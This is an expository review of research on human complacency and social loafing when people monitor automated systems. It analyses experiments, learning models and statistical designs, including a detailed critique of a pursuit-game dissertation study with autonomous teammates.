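Merritt and colleagues identify older problems with the scale. Its developers derived four components (confidence, reliance, trust and safety) from the answers of 139 people, about seven per item, which is too few to establish such a structure reliably. Later researchers have often ignored the components and used one total score. Some items refer to video recorders and library card catalogues. The original publication printed only 12 of the 16 scored items, and Merritt and colleagues could not obtain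 the other four.

The replacement questionnaire has ten items, none of which mentions a particular device. The answers formed two groups. Those about using automation to reduce workload correlated moderately with the old scale, but those about monitoring did not. This supports the suspicion that the old questionnaire measures what people think of automation more than how closely they would watch it.

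The monitoring items accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often respondents said they would check an automated system. To validate the new scale against behaviour, researchers would have to give it to participants before a task with a monitoring benchmark, then check whether those with high scores fell further short of the benchmark.

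## Following complacency through a session

A total score for a session can't show whether a person became complacent during it. Suppose two people each catch 12 of 20 failures in an hour, with ten failures in each half hour. One catches six in each half, while the other catches nine in the first and three in the second. Both score 60 percent, but only the second person's monitoring got worse. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, make a similar objection to research on trust, most of which relies on a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. Two people can give the same final rating even if their trust developed quite differently.

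Averaging over a group can also make abrupt changes look gradual. If ten people each stop checking abruptly, at ten different times, the group's detection rate falls gradually. The experimenter therefore needs to know when each failure happened and whether each person caught it.

### Four reasons why detection might fall

The effect Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 appeared after about 20 minutes. At least four processes could lower detection over a period that long.

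The first is learning. Each time the agent works, the person has more reason to expect it to work again and may check it less. This is sensible as long as their checking stays at or above the monitoring benchmark.

Sustained attention also declines. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews research finding that people get worse at detecting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them. They may still be trying and looking at the display as often as before.

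A bored person may not be tired, because boredom comes from having too little worth doing, whereas fatigue comes from effort and carries over from one task to the next.

Finally, people may change their strategy. Someone who has been reading four gauges one at a time may start checking them all at a glance, which saves time but makes small shifts easier to miss.

Each process needs its own control condition:

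| Process | Control condition | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that the agent is reliable | Halfway through, some participants get a new agent that performs exactly like the old one | They check the new agent more than the others check the old one |
| Declining sustained attention | Another group watches for equally rare faults without automation | Detection falls about as much in this group |
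| Fatigue or boredom | Another group does an unrelated task for an hour before starting with the agent | This group detects few failures from the start |
| Change of strategy | Another group follows a fixed routine of checks throughout | Detection falls less in this group |

These controls overlap somewhat. The novelty of a new agent might relieve boredom, so the experimenter should announce it as plainly as possible. The unrelated task should be demanding when testing for fatigue and dull when testing for boredom.

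Experimenters can also change how reliable people expect an agent to be without giving them any experience of it. *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) examined how expected rather than experienced reliability affects the detection of one failure in simulated air traffic control. If people who expect high reliability are worse at detecting failures from the first minute, time on the task cannot be the reason.

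One result suggests that fatigue is not the whole explanation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that returning an automated task to people for a while during the session improved their monitoring of the automation. Extra work probably wouldn't have helped if they had simply been tired. But the change could have relieved boredom or reminded them what a fault looked like, so the result doesn't show which of the other processes was responsible.

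### One failure, early or late

The most direct way to study the effect of time is to give each person a single failure and vary when it happens. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) did this in 30-minute sessions. Each person had a simple monitoring task, a complex one alone, or a complex one alongside other tasks. With the simple task, and with the complex task alongside others, more people detected the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. With the complex task alone, people detected it equally well in both periods.

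The decline with several tasks fits the idea that people neglect a dependable system in favour of other work. Participants with only the simple task had no other work to turn to, so their decline needs another explanation, such as boredom or a loss of sustained attention. The complex task may have been interesting enough to hold people's attention for half an hour. The two declines may have had different causes, even though they look the same in the detection scores.

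The design also can't separate learning from the effects of time. People whose failure came late had worked longer and had seen more than twice as much faultless automation as most of those whose failure came early. Giving one group a new agent for the last ten minutes would help to distinguish the two.

### How people learn an agent's reliability

The learning explanation assumes that people keep a running estimate of how often the agent is right. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* examines how people update this estimate in three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. The final analysis included 240 students. For each vessel on a map, students chose a classification, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the right answer and estimated the chance that the aid would be right next time.

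The aid's reliability changed without warning. In the first experiment, it was 90 percent for one group and 60 percent for the other over the first 40 vessels, then 75 percent for both over the next 80. In the second, it stayed at 75 percent for one group and switched between 95 and 55 percent every 40 vessels for two others. In the third, it dropped from 90 percent to 70, 50 or 30 percent for 40 vessels and then returned to 90. The students' estimates moved towards the true reliability with a delay and never fully reached it. The aid's most recent result affected their estimates particularly strongly.

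The simplest model that fits this pattern reasonably well is the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. A version with two learning rates fitted best in seven of the eight conditions. In this version, a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and normally uses the slow one but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than some threshold, as if the aid had changed.

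Under this model, a person's stated confidence can drop sharply after two errors in a row and recover after one correct recommendation. The average values for the high-reliability group in the first experiment were about 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 0.31 for the threshold. If someone with those values starts with both estimates at 90 percent, one error lowers the slow estimate to 87 percent and the fast one to 59. The gap is below the threshold, so the person says 87. After a second error, the estimates are 85 and 38. The gap now exceeds the threshold, so the person says 38. One correct recommendation then raises the fast estimate to 60, which brings the gap back below the threshold, and the person says 85.

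However, many people did not learn this way. For 83 percent of the students, one model clearly fitted better than the others. Of these students, between 7 and 47 percent, depending on the condition, were best fitted by a model with no learning. Some of them may not have been trying to keep track of the aid.

The students learned the right answer every time, whether or not they had checked the aid, but a supervisor who misses a failure may never find out about it. If an agent is right 90 percent of the time and the supervisor notices only half of its errors, it will seem right 95 percent of the time. The supervisor might then check it even less and notice even fewer errors. The 2024 study could not have shown this cycle, because it measured how reliable people thought the aid was, not how often they checked it.

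### Mind wandering

People may also miss failures because they are thinking about something else. In their 2017 review, Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency could free attention for unrelated thoughts, but they also consider whether mind wandering might make people complacent. If complacency causes mind wandering, people's minds should wander more when the agent is more reliable.

*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) tested this with 16 volunteers from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. In each of two sessions, held on separate days and lasting about 50 minutes, the volunteers supervised an autopilot steering a drone around 67 clusters of obstacles. The autopilot turned the wrong way 27 times (40 percent) in one session and five times (7 percent) in the other. The volunteers acknowledged each manoeuvre with a click, and ordered an emergency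 descent if the drone was about to hit something. About every two minutes, they were asked on a second screen what they had been thinking about.

Thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30 percent of reports in the first ten minutes to 47 percent in the last ten. The volunteers noticed the difference between the autopilots, rating their trust in the reliable one at 3.8 out of 5 on average and in the unreliable one at 2.9. But their minds did not wander significantly more with the reliable autopilot, and the difference in mind-wandering between the two did not grow significantly during the session.

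Gouraud and colleagues conclude in their title that mind wandering is independent of reliability, which goes further than their data allow. They tested 16 people, who varied a great deal, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also point out that complacency may take longer to develop than their sessions lasted. But mind wandering clearly increased even with an autopilot that failed two times in five, so an experimenter who tested only a reliable agent might have wrongly attributed the increase to its reliability.

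The volunteers caught about 92 percent of the reliable autopilot's errors and 87 percent of the unreliable one's. (The paper gives these figures the other way round, which must be a slip, because it pairs the 87 percent with an average of 23 detected errors and the reliable autopilot made only five.) Three of those five errors came in the last quarter of the session, when mind wandering was most common, and the volunteers still caught nearly all of them. An orange circle appeared around any obstacle the drone got too close to, which may have brought their attention back in time. Mind wandering would probably do more harm with a display that gave no such warning.

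### What happens after a first failure

A first failure gives people a reason to check more, and the experimenter can see how long the change lasts. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. As in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, an automated aid diagnosed each fault, and the students could open readings to verify the diagnosis. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, after five correct ones for half of the students and after 20 for the rest, who worked for two hours. Half of each group had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start.

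Nine of the 44 students who were encountering their first failure (20 percent) followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had already encountered one (5 percent). *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises earlier experiments of this kind, in which between 21 and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

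In the two-hour sessions, students who had met an early failure opened 97.4 percent of the readings needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0 percent for the others. Neither figure changed significantly over the two hours. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and was still low five correct diagnoses later. It recovered slowly over the next ten, while these students kept checking just as carefully, but it never reached the level of the students who had seen no failure.

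Reichenbach and colleagues expected complacency to grow over time, because a person who skips a check and suffers no harm has a reason to skip the next one. Their results don't support this. Six of the 22 students who saw their first wrong diagnosis after five correct ones followed it, compared with three of the 22 who saw it after 20. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one expected. However, the experimenters had warned everyone to verify every diagnosis, and the students opened nearly all the readings they needed. This made it hard to tell whether the effect of an early wrong diagnosis would have worn off, or whether checking would have declined without the warning.

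The clicks also did not show everything that went wrong. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it, but four of those five did not seem to have properly taken in what they saw. If attention fades in this way during a session, a record of clicks will not show it.

A failure can make people more careful only if they know about it. In the life-support simulation, an alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, so even a student who had accepted the wrong diagnosis found out it was wrong. In the gauge task, a missed failure disappeared after ten seconds. This may help explain why people with constant automation went on missing failures even though it failed repeatedly.

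How quickly confidence returns probably depends on what the person was used to. The vessel-classification students saw errors regularly, so another one told them little. The life-support students had seen only correct diagnoses during their practice with the aid, and the early failure was their first evidence from experience that it could be wrong. Guo and Yang's model of trust also gives most people a stronger reaction to failures than to successes. In one of their examples, a failure has a weight of 50 and a success a weight of 20. With those weights, trust in an agent that is right 90 percent of the time would eventually settle at

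(0.9 × 20) / (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50) = 0.78,

so the person would trust it less than its reliability warranted. But the model gives an old failure as much weight as a recent one. The 2024 study found that a simpler Bayesian model with the same property was the best fit for very few students, because they paid most attention to recent results.

People can also respond to a failure by changing their strategy without checking more. In two experiments, Youmans and Ohlsson found that trained operators of a simulated machine adapted to a failed instrument by adopting a worse decision rule, even though they could have used a different source of information. An experimenter who looked only at what these operators checked might conclude that the failure had not affected them.

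### Analysing change over time

To test whether complacency grows faster with a more reliable agent, an experimenter can model the chance of detecting each failure. If *p* is that chance, the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The model is

log-odds of detection = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × condition + *b*₂ × time + *b*₃ × condition × time + *u*.

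Condition is 0 for the less reliable agent and 1 for the more reliable one, and time is the number of ten-minute blocks since the session began. The last term, *u*, differs from person to person and is higher for people who detect more failures throughout. Without it, the analysis would treat 20 responses from one person as coming from 20 people.

The interaction term, *b*₃, tests the claim. Suppose both groups start with an 80 percent chance of detecting a failure, *b*₂ is −0.1 and *b*₃ is −0.2. With the less reliable agent, the log-odds of detection fall by 0.1 per block, and after six blocks the chance is 69 percent. With the more reliable agent, they fall by 0.3 per block, and the chance is 40 percent.

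Fatigue that affects both groups equally is part of *b*₂, so it can't produce an interaction. But a reliable agent may be more boring to supervise, or its rarer failures may be harder to spot. Either could make *b*₃ negative, so the control conditions are still necessary.

When groups start at different levels, equal declines in the model's log-odds can mean very different increases in missed failures. A fall of 1 in the log-odds takes one person from catching 95 percent of failures to catching 87 percent, and another from 60 to 36 percent. The experimenter should therefore report the predicted percentages along with the interaction.

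Gouraud and colleagues analysed mind wandering with a similar model, but their outcome was the percentage of reports in each ten-minute block. They added time, then condition, then the interaction between the two, and tested whether each improved the fit. Only time improved it for unrelated thoughts. They let average levels differ between people but had too little data to let rates of change differ as well.

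A growth-curve model does allow this. It estimates a starting level and a rate of change for each person, and can include a bend if performance drops quickly and then levels off. The experimenter can then see whether the more reliable agent made everyone a little worse or made a few people stop checking altogether. This takes many observations per person. Guo and Yang used an existing dataset in which 39 people had rated their trust after each of 100 trials. They distinguished three patterns, which they called the Bayesian decision maker, the oscillator and the disbeliever.

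When the agent itself gets worse, the experimenter can measure how far its reliability has to fall before people notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* does this with data from a task in which people inspected smartphone screens for scratches. For each monitoring period, it estimates the loss of reliability at which a person has a 50 percent chance of reporting a failure. If that threshold rose during a session while reliability kept falling at the same rate, people would be taking longer to notice the decline.

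### How many failures to schedule

These models need data, and each failure gives only one yes-or-no result. Suppose 40 people each meet one failure and 20 detect it. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or 0.079, so the 95 percent margin of error is about 15 percentage points. If half of the 40 meet the failure early and half meet it late, the margin for the difference between the groups is about 31 points. If detection fell from 65 to 40 percent, the experimenter might well find no significant change.

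With 20 failures per person, there are 800 observations, but those from the same person tend to be alike. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.3, the variance of the average detection rate is

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7

times as large as it would be with 800 independent observations. The 800 are then worth only about 119, and the margin of error is about 9 points instead of 3.5. Most of the improvement comes from the first few failures. Five per person would already bring the margin down to about 10 points, and no number of failures could bring it below about 8.5 without more people.

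Repeated failures are much more useful for measuring change, because they let the experimenter compare each person with themselves. With ten early failures and ten late ones per person, the margin for the change in detection is about 6 points, assuming everyone changes by the same amount. With one failure per person, the experimenter would need more than 1,100 people to get the same margin.

People who reach the late failures in this design have already had ten chances to learn that the agent fails. In the life-support experiment, a single earlier failure cut the share of students who followed a wrong diagnosis from 20 to 5 percent. The design with 20 failures would therefore give a precise estimate of how people monitor an agent they expect to fail, but not of how they monitor one that has never failed.

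Experimenters can avoid some of this conflict by measuring checking while the agent is working properly, as Reichenbach and colleagues did with the correct diagnoses. They can use a click log or an eye tracker to record a person's checking during an hour in which the agent doesn't fail, then introduce one failure at the end to test whether the people who checked too little are the ones who miss it.

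## An experiment with one person and two autonomous teammates

People could check a diagnosis in the life-support experiment and a route in the convoy experiment. A person working beside autonomous teammates may have nothing to approve and no readings to open, so an experimenter has to look for complacency in how the person does their own share of the task.

In 2020, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed measuring complacency with a pursuit game, in which a person and software agents with the same abilities chase a target. They planned to vary the reliability of trained agents, score complacency from what the players did, and compare those scores with questionnaires about trust and complacency. They wanted to estimate how much of the variation in people's performance was due to complacency, and eventually to adjust the agents to suit each person. But they defined complacency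 as over-trust, an attitude that a player's movements reveal only indirectly.

Rodriguez used the same kind of game in a study published in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2022 and adapted for the dissertation a year later. The agents now followed fixed rules. The study measured captures, situation awareness and trust, but had no behavioural score for complacency. The dissertation's main idea is that a "good enough" agent, whose imperfections are visible, may keep its human partner more alert than an agent that hardly ever errs. In two earlier experiments in the dissertation, people sometimes learned more about a task when the software advising them was less reliable, which gives this idea some support.

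### Chasing a faster prey

The player is one of three "predators", which score by bumping into a "prey". The prey accelerates faster than the predators and has a higher top speed, 1.3 units per second against 1.0. A collision throws predator and prey apart, and for half a second afterwards no predator can score.

One agent, the chaser, always heads for the prey's current position. The other, the interceptor, uses the prey's position and velocity to head for where the prey will soon be. The prey's software draws lines through the midpoints between each pair of predators, finds the six points where these lines meet the edge of the arena, and sends the prey to the point farthest from the predators overall.

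The player cannot message, correct or take control of the agents, so the role is close to that of a pure peer. The player also has to take part, because catching a faster prey alone would be very hard.

Rodriguez recruited 104 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and paid each 10 dollars. Half played with two high-reliability agents and half with two low-reliability ones. The software displaced the agents' destinations at random, about 10 percent of the time for the high-reliability agents and 75 percent for the low-reliability ones. After two practice rounds, everyone played 20 rounds of 30 seconds. They filled in questionnaires after rounds 2, 10 and 18. In rounds 4, 10 and 16, the game froze at a random moment, and participants had to show where all four players had been and which way each was heading.

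Teams did better with the less reliable agents:

| Average captures per round | High-reliability agents | Low-reliability agents |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.45 | 1.38 |
| Chaser | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Interceptor | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| Whole team | 3.50 | 3.87 |

(One passage of the dissertation puts the low-reliability chaser at 1.26, but only 1.23, the figure given with the graph of the scores, makes the three players add up to 3.87.)

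People's own captures fell slightly, though not significantly, when they should have risen if imperfect teammates had made people more alert. Almost all of the team's gain came from the chaser. The person's share of the captures also dropped, from 41 to 36 percent, mainly because the chaser had started to score more. An experimenter who looked only at that share might have concluded that people were leaving the work to the agents.

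### Why a disturbed chaser caught more

Even a chaser that works exactly as designed is bad at catching the prey. Suppose the prey runs around a circle with a radius of 0.8 units at its full speed of 1.3 units per second. If we ignore momentum, a chaser that always heads straight for it at 1.0 units per second settles on a smaller circle, with a radius of about 0.62 units. It completes each lap in the same time as the prey and stays about half a unit behind, which is too far to score because its centre has to come within 0.125 units of the prey's.

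Rodriguez mapped where the players spent their time and found something similar. The prey mostly circled near the edge of the arena, and the undisturbed chaser circled after it. The disturbed chaser roamed all over the arena.

The disturbed chaser gets a new false destination every quarter of a second and can travel at most a quarter of a unit in that time, so it never gets far towards any of them. The random shifts tend to cancel out, so it still follows the prey, but on a wandering path that may cut across the circle and meet the prey on its way round. The prey's escape route also depends on where the predators are, and the prey took more routes near the centre in the low-reliability condition.

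The wider coverage seems a better explanation than Rodriguez's suggestion that the disturbance made the chaser behave more like an interceptor, since a random shift is as likely to send the chaser behind the prey as ahead of it. The wider coverage also fits the small change in the interceptor's score, because the interceptor already covered most of the arena and had less to gain from wandering.

Other simulations from the Army Research Laboratory suggest that the chaser was a weak starting point. In *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition*, Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues (2022) tested the same two strategies against a prey that had learned to escape by reinforcement learning, a method of training software through trial and reward. Across 1,000 test runs, three chasers made 144 captures. Replacing one of them with an interceptor raised the total to 907, and three interceptors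 made 1,377.

The comparison is inexact because that prey did not follow Rodriguez's escape rule and nobody disturbed its pursuers, but it also escaped by circling. Pursuers that had learned to hunt through the same kind of training made 99,700 captures, so even the interceptor's rule was far from the best available. "High reliability" in the pursuit game therefore meant that the agents closely followed a mediocre plan.

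A simulation could have revealed this before anyone played. Rodriguez used simulations to choose how often the agents switched between states, but simulating whole rounds with a scripted third predator would also have shown how many captures each condition produced. Disturbing one agent at a time could have shown whether the chaser gained from its own wandering or from a disturbed interceptor driving the prey towards it.

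### Checking the statistics

Rodriguez compared the two conditions with the Mann-Whitney test, which pairs every score in one group with every score in the other. The test statistic, *U*, is the number of pairs in which one group's score is higher, with a tie counting as half. Each condition had 52 people who each played 20 rounds, which gives 1,040 scores per condition and 1,040 × 1,040 = 1,081,600 pairs.

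For the person's own captures, *U* was 555,210. The high-reliability group therefore won

555,210 / 1,081,600 = 51.3 percent

of the pairs, hardly better than a coin toss. Yet the dissertation claims that the participant with high-reliability agents outperforms the other in 91 percent of pairs. That cannot be right for single rounds, and it is no more plausible for each person's average over 20 rounds. The group averages differ by only 0.07 captures. To win 91 percent of pairs with so small a lead, people in the same group would have to be almost identical, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Luck alone would make them differ more than that. If captures come at random, a person's average over 20 rounds has a standard deviation of about √(1.4/20), or 0.26, even when everyone is equally skilled.

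In the same calculation for the whole team, the low-reliability condition came out ahead in 55 percent of the pairs. The reversal is therefore modest, and anyone comparing one round from each condition would often have seen the opposite.

The dissertation also contradicts itself about the interceptor. It calls the rise from 1.20 to 1.26 captures "close but non-significant" but gives a *p*-value below 0.001, which would be highly significant. The *U* it reports, 515,826.5, corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.06, so the wording is right and the printed *p*-value is presumably an error.

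More seriously, these tests treat the 2,080 scores as if each came from a different person, although rounds by the same person tend to be alike. If all scores are independent, the team difference is about 4.1 standard errors from zero. If any two rounds by the same team have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 19ρ), and the difference is no longer significant at the 5 percent level if ρ is above about 0.18. Rodriguez does not report ρ. It could easily be that high, because a skilled player scores well in round after round, but it could also be lower, because the agents make more than half of the captures.

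There is good evidence that the disturbance helped the chaser, and much weaker evidence that it helped the team. The chaser's improvement would remain significant even with a correlation of 0.7, and a software agent's scores are unlikely to be that consistent from round to round.

Rodriguez also looked for indirect effects of reliability on performance, through trust, motivation or situation awareness. Structural equation modelling can test for such effects by fitting several regressions together, so that trust, for example, can be an outcome in one and a predictor in another. Rodriguez tested 46 models. The final one fits the data very well, but the good fit is weaker evidence after so many attempts, because each revision can fit chance features of the sample. It also estimates 36 parameters from 104 people, fewer than three people per parameter.

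To account for the repeated testing, Rodriguez used a correction that aims to limit false findings to 15 percent of those accepted. Rodriguez calls the model exploratory and asks readers not to treat it as definitive, which is fair because only a new group of players could show whether its paths are real.

In the final model, reliability had no effect on trust. People who trusted the agents more had slightly better situation awareness, the opposite of what one would expect from complacency research. Rodriguez suggests that the players stayed aware of their teammates because they depended on them to catch the prey. That may be so, but the awareness scores need a closer look.

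### What players knew when the game froze

Each answer in the freeze test received two scores:

position score = 1 − distance from the true position / 2.83

direction score = (cos θ + 1) / 2

The 2.83 is the diagonal of the arena, and θ is the angle between the remembered direction and the true one. A perfect answer scores 1 on both measures, but random directions still score 0.5 on average. If the players are equally likely to be anywhere in the arena, random positions score about 0.63, and putting every icon in the middle scores about 0.73.

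The participants' average direction scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.59, and their position scores from 0.68 to 0.71. They did only a little better than random guessing, and on position probably no better than someone who put every icon in the middle. They may have known more while playing than they could reproduce afterwards. When the game froze, the software moved all the icons to the top of the screen, and participants had to drag four of them into place and then set four arrows.

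Scores were so close to guesswork that this test could hardly have detected a loss of awareness. The only significant difference between the conditions was in scores for the direction of the prey at the first freeze, when people with high-reliability agents averaged 0.594 and people with low-reliability agents 0.469. That difference may well be chance, because its *p*-value was 0.049 and it was one of 16 such tests. The lower score was also below what guessing would produce. The high-reliability group then got worse and the low-reliability group improved, with the fitted trends bringing both to about 0.54 by the last freeze. Rodriguez suggests that over-trust might explain the decline, but the difference between the trends was not significant.

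Situation awareness was still the strongest predictor of captures in the final model. That relationship may partly reflect how seriously each person took a short online job, since someone who rushed through the freeze questions probably also played carelessly.

The trust ratings are also hard to interpret. The median was 4.5 out of 7 with high-reliability agents and 4 with low-reliability ones. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.09), but a real drop of half a point is quite possible. The ratings came from two statements, "My team is dependable" and "I am wary of my team". Both are about the whole team, including the player, and a player could rate them by thinking about the score. Each person also met only one kind of agent, and someone who had never seen an undisturbed chaser had little reason to think that a disturbed one's wandering was a fault.

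### Players in the corners

The position maps show that people often stayed in the corners of the arena. Anyone scoring complacency from movement, the method planned in the 2020 proposal, might conclude that they were idle. Rodriguez thinks they may have been waiting there for the agents to drive the prey towards them. This would be sensible, because a predator slower than the prey cannot win a straight chase and the prey's escape points are all on the edge of the arena.

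The maps combine all players and all rounds, so they cannot settle the question. They would look much the same whether a quarter of the players sat still throughout or all of them waited for a quarter of the time.

Rodriguez's software also recorded each player's control inputs, which could help distinguish players lying in wait from idle ones. A researcher could pick out every moment when the prey came within, say, half a unit of a stationary player. A player lying in wait should move towards it almost at once, while an idle one would stay put or react late. The researcher could also compare how many captures per minute people made from the corners and from elsewhere, since a higher rate from waiting in the corners would mean that their lack of movement was skill.

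Idleness alone would not show that a player was complacent about the agents, because the player might be bored, or might be happy to let the others do the work, which is closer to social loafing. Complacency means neglecting a duty to check, and the game gave players no such duty. They had no way to report or correct a disturbance, so the experimenter could not count the failures they missed. Ten minutes of play may also have been too short, since the effect reported in 1993 took about 20 minutes to appear.

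### A version that could measure complacency

The dissertation's next experiment, with 119 people, avoids several of these problems by using a simpler task. In a warehouse game, the player decides whether a package contains the right item, using a scanner with a very noisy picture and a robot's recommendation to send or reject the package. Every recommendation is right or wrong, so incorrect acceptances are easy to count. But the robot only gives advice, so the experiment doesn't test autonomous teammates.

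An experimenter who kept the pursuit game would first have to design failures that make the agents less useful. Both agents could be interceptors, and at scripted moments one of them could lock on to an empty corner for ten seconds. The experimenter would run simulated rounds beforehand to confirm that this reduces the team's captures. The agents' strategy would stay the same, and only their ability to locate the prey would vary. Dekarske and colleagues similarly separated strategy from capability in their search game.

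Players would also need a duty to check the agents and a way to do it. Holding down one key could show where each agent is heading but prevent the player from accelerating. A second key could reset an agent that has locked on to the wrong place, and the instructions would make resetting part of the player's job. The software could then log every check, missed failure and unnecessary reset. Laboratory eye trackers are impractical for players at home, but this log would provide some of the information that Wright and colleagues got from eye movements. However, the player would take on a small supervisory role in addition to the peer role.

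Because checking the agents involves a trade-off, researchers can calculate a monitoring benchmark. A scripted player could play thousands of simulated rounds and check the agents every 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds. The interval that produces the most captures at a given failure rate is the best one for a player of that skill. People who check less often than that and lose captures as a result are probably complacent.

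The two groups should also face the same test. After 30 minutes with either reliable or unreliable agents, everyone could play final rounds in which the agents fail at the same moments. People used to reliable agents would have good reason to check less at first, because nobody would have told them that the agents had changed. Counting how many failures they notice before they check as often as the other group would be more informative than measuring that initial difference.

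Questionnaires that ask about each agent separately could help establish whether players noticed the failures. After every trial, Dekarske and colleagues had people rate three statements: that they were familiar with the agent's strategy, that the agent was reliable and that they trusted it. Someone who rates a failing interceptor low on reliability has noticed the problem, however they rate their trust in it.

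A questionnaire would be a poor way to predict who will neglect the agents. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (2023) tested a psychological questionnaire that earlier researchers had hoped would predict whether people comply with an AI. The questionnaire failed in two experiments, and in a third the correlation was the opposite of what its creators had predicted. A simple behavioural measure predicted later compliance better. In the pursuit game, Rodriguez measured complacency potential by averaging people's answers to two statements, one about letting automation reduce their workload and one about monitoring it, although Merritt and colleagues had found that these are separate tendencies. The number of checks a person makes in the first few rounds might be a more useful predictor.

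The experimenter should choose one statistical model in advance, and it should allow for differences between players. With 52 people in each group, ten failures per person and a correlation of 0.3 between one person's responses, the margin of error for the difference in detection rates would be about 12 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a large effect, such as a fall from 80 to 60 percent. Detecting a difference of five points would require several times as many players, which is more feasible with an online game than with a flight simulator.

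## Reduced effort when work is shared

A player who waited in a corner during the pursuit game may have been leaving the chase to the agents, which would be closer to social loafing than to complacency. Both look like reduced effort, but the experimenter has to measure complacency against the checking that the job requires and loafing against what the same person would do without a partner.

A supervisor who works alone and neglects an autopilot may be complacent but can't be loafing, because loafing requires shared work. A writer who leaves most of a joint report to a co-author may be loafing, but would be complacent only if someone had asked them to check the co-author's pages. The two overlap when the shared work is checking. Two people who monitor the same machine are loafing if each relaxes because the other is there, and they are also complacent if they check less than they should and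 miss a failure.

### Why a peer might do less

People may hold back because their effort seems dispensable. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) summarises a review by Karau and Williams, who found more loafing when a partner performs well, when the members' contributions overlap, when the task seems unimportant and when nobody can tell who did what. Suppose a robot finds 95 of every 100 defects before a person inspects the same goods. A thorough search is as tiring for the person as it would be without the robot, but it can find at most five new defects instead of 100.

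Sharing a task also divides the responsibility for it. Someone who is solely responsible for a gauge knows they will be blamed for a missed fault. If two people share the gauge, both may relax, even if neither is especially good at the job.

Sometimes, though, leaving work to a partner is efficient. Dell'Acqua models this choice in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. In a simplified version, a person earns one dollar for a correct decision, and careful work always produces one but takes effort worth 20 cents. If an AI adviser is right 75 percent of the time, following it blindly earns 75 cents on average and careful work nets 80, so the person works. If the adviser is right 85 percent of the time, following it earns 85 cents, so the person stops working. The better adviser lowers accuracy from 100 to 85 percent but leaves the person 5 cents better off. An employer who loses much more than a dollar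 on each mistake would still want the person to do the work.

### Measuring a peer's effort

A person's share of the team's output is a poor measure of effort because it can fall when a partner improves, as in the pursuit game. For example, if a robot and a person sort 100 parcels and the robot takes as many as it can, a faster robot leaves fewer for the person.

| | Robot sorts | Left for the person | Person sorts | Person's share of output | Person's rate per opportunity |
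|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot | 50 | 50 | 40 | 44% | 80% |
| Better robot | 80 | 20 | 16 | 17% | 80% |
| Better robot, person tries less | 80 | 20 | 8 | 9% | 40% |

When the robot improves, the person's share drops from 44 to 17 percent, although they still sort 80 percent of the parcels that reach them. In the last row, they sort only 40 percent of the parcels that reach them, which is much better evidence of loafing.

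Actions per opportunity can mislead too. Someone with 20 parcels has more time for each than someone with 50, so they might be making less effort even if their rate stays at 80 percent. The rate may also fall without any loss of effort if the better robot takes all the easy parcels and leaves the awkward ones. To deal with both problems, the experimenter can give people who work alone the same 20 parcels and the same amount of time. Dividing the person's contribution with a partner by their contribution alone then shows how much the partner's presence changed it.

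*Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience* (Chiou, 2016) used a measure of this kind in a peer task in which the participant and a software agent each ran a simulated hospital and could ask each other for staff. Chiou scored the percentage of valid requests that participants accepted, so participants didn't score lower just because the agent rarely asked. Participants accepted more requests from a cooperative agent than from an uncooperative one. In a second version, where each side gave staff without negotiating, they gave sooner to the cooperative agent. A person who contributes less may therefore be responding in kind to an unhelpful partner, rather than loafing or being complacent.

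Time spent and area covered are useful measures of effort when the task is a search. But time also falls with practice and can rise when people are confused. A record of the area covered shows where someone searched, but not how attentively.

### Two people checking one automated system

In safety-critical workplaces, more than one person often monitors the same automated system, so that one can catch what another misses. Dietlind Cymek used two experiments to test whether this works, described in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Participants monitored and cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks. Some monitored alone and others shared the monitoring with a human partner. Among those with partners, Cymek told some that only the team's performance would count and told the others to expect individual feedback afterwards.

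Participants who expected no individual feedback made significantly fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25 percent fewer automation failures. Their teams did no better than one person, even when Cymek combined the partners' results. Participants who expected individual feedback monitored about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person.

Loafing can cancel most of the benefit of adding a second person. Suppose someone working alone finds 80 percent of failures. Two people who each found 80 percent independently would miss only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2) and find 96 percent between them. If loafing makes each of them find a quarter fewer, or 60 percent, together they find 84 percent, only 4 points more than one person working alone.

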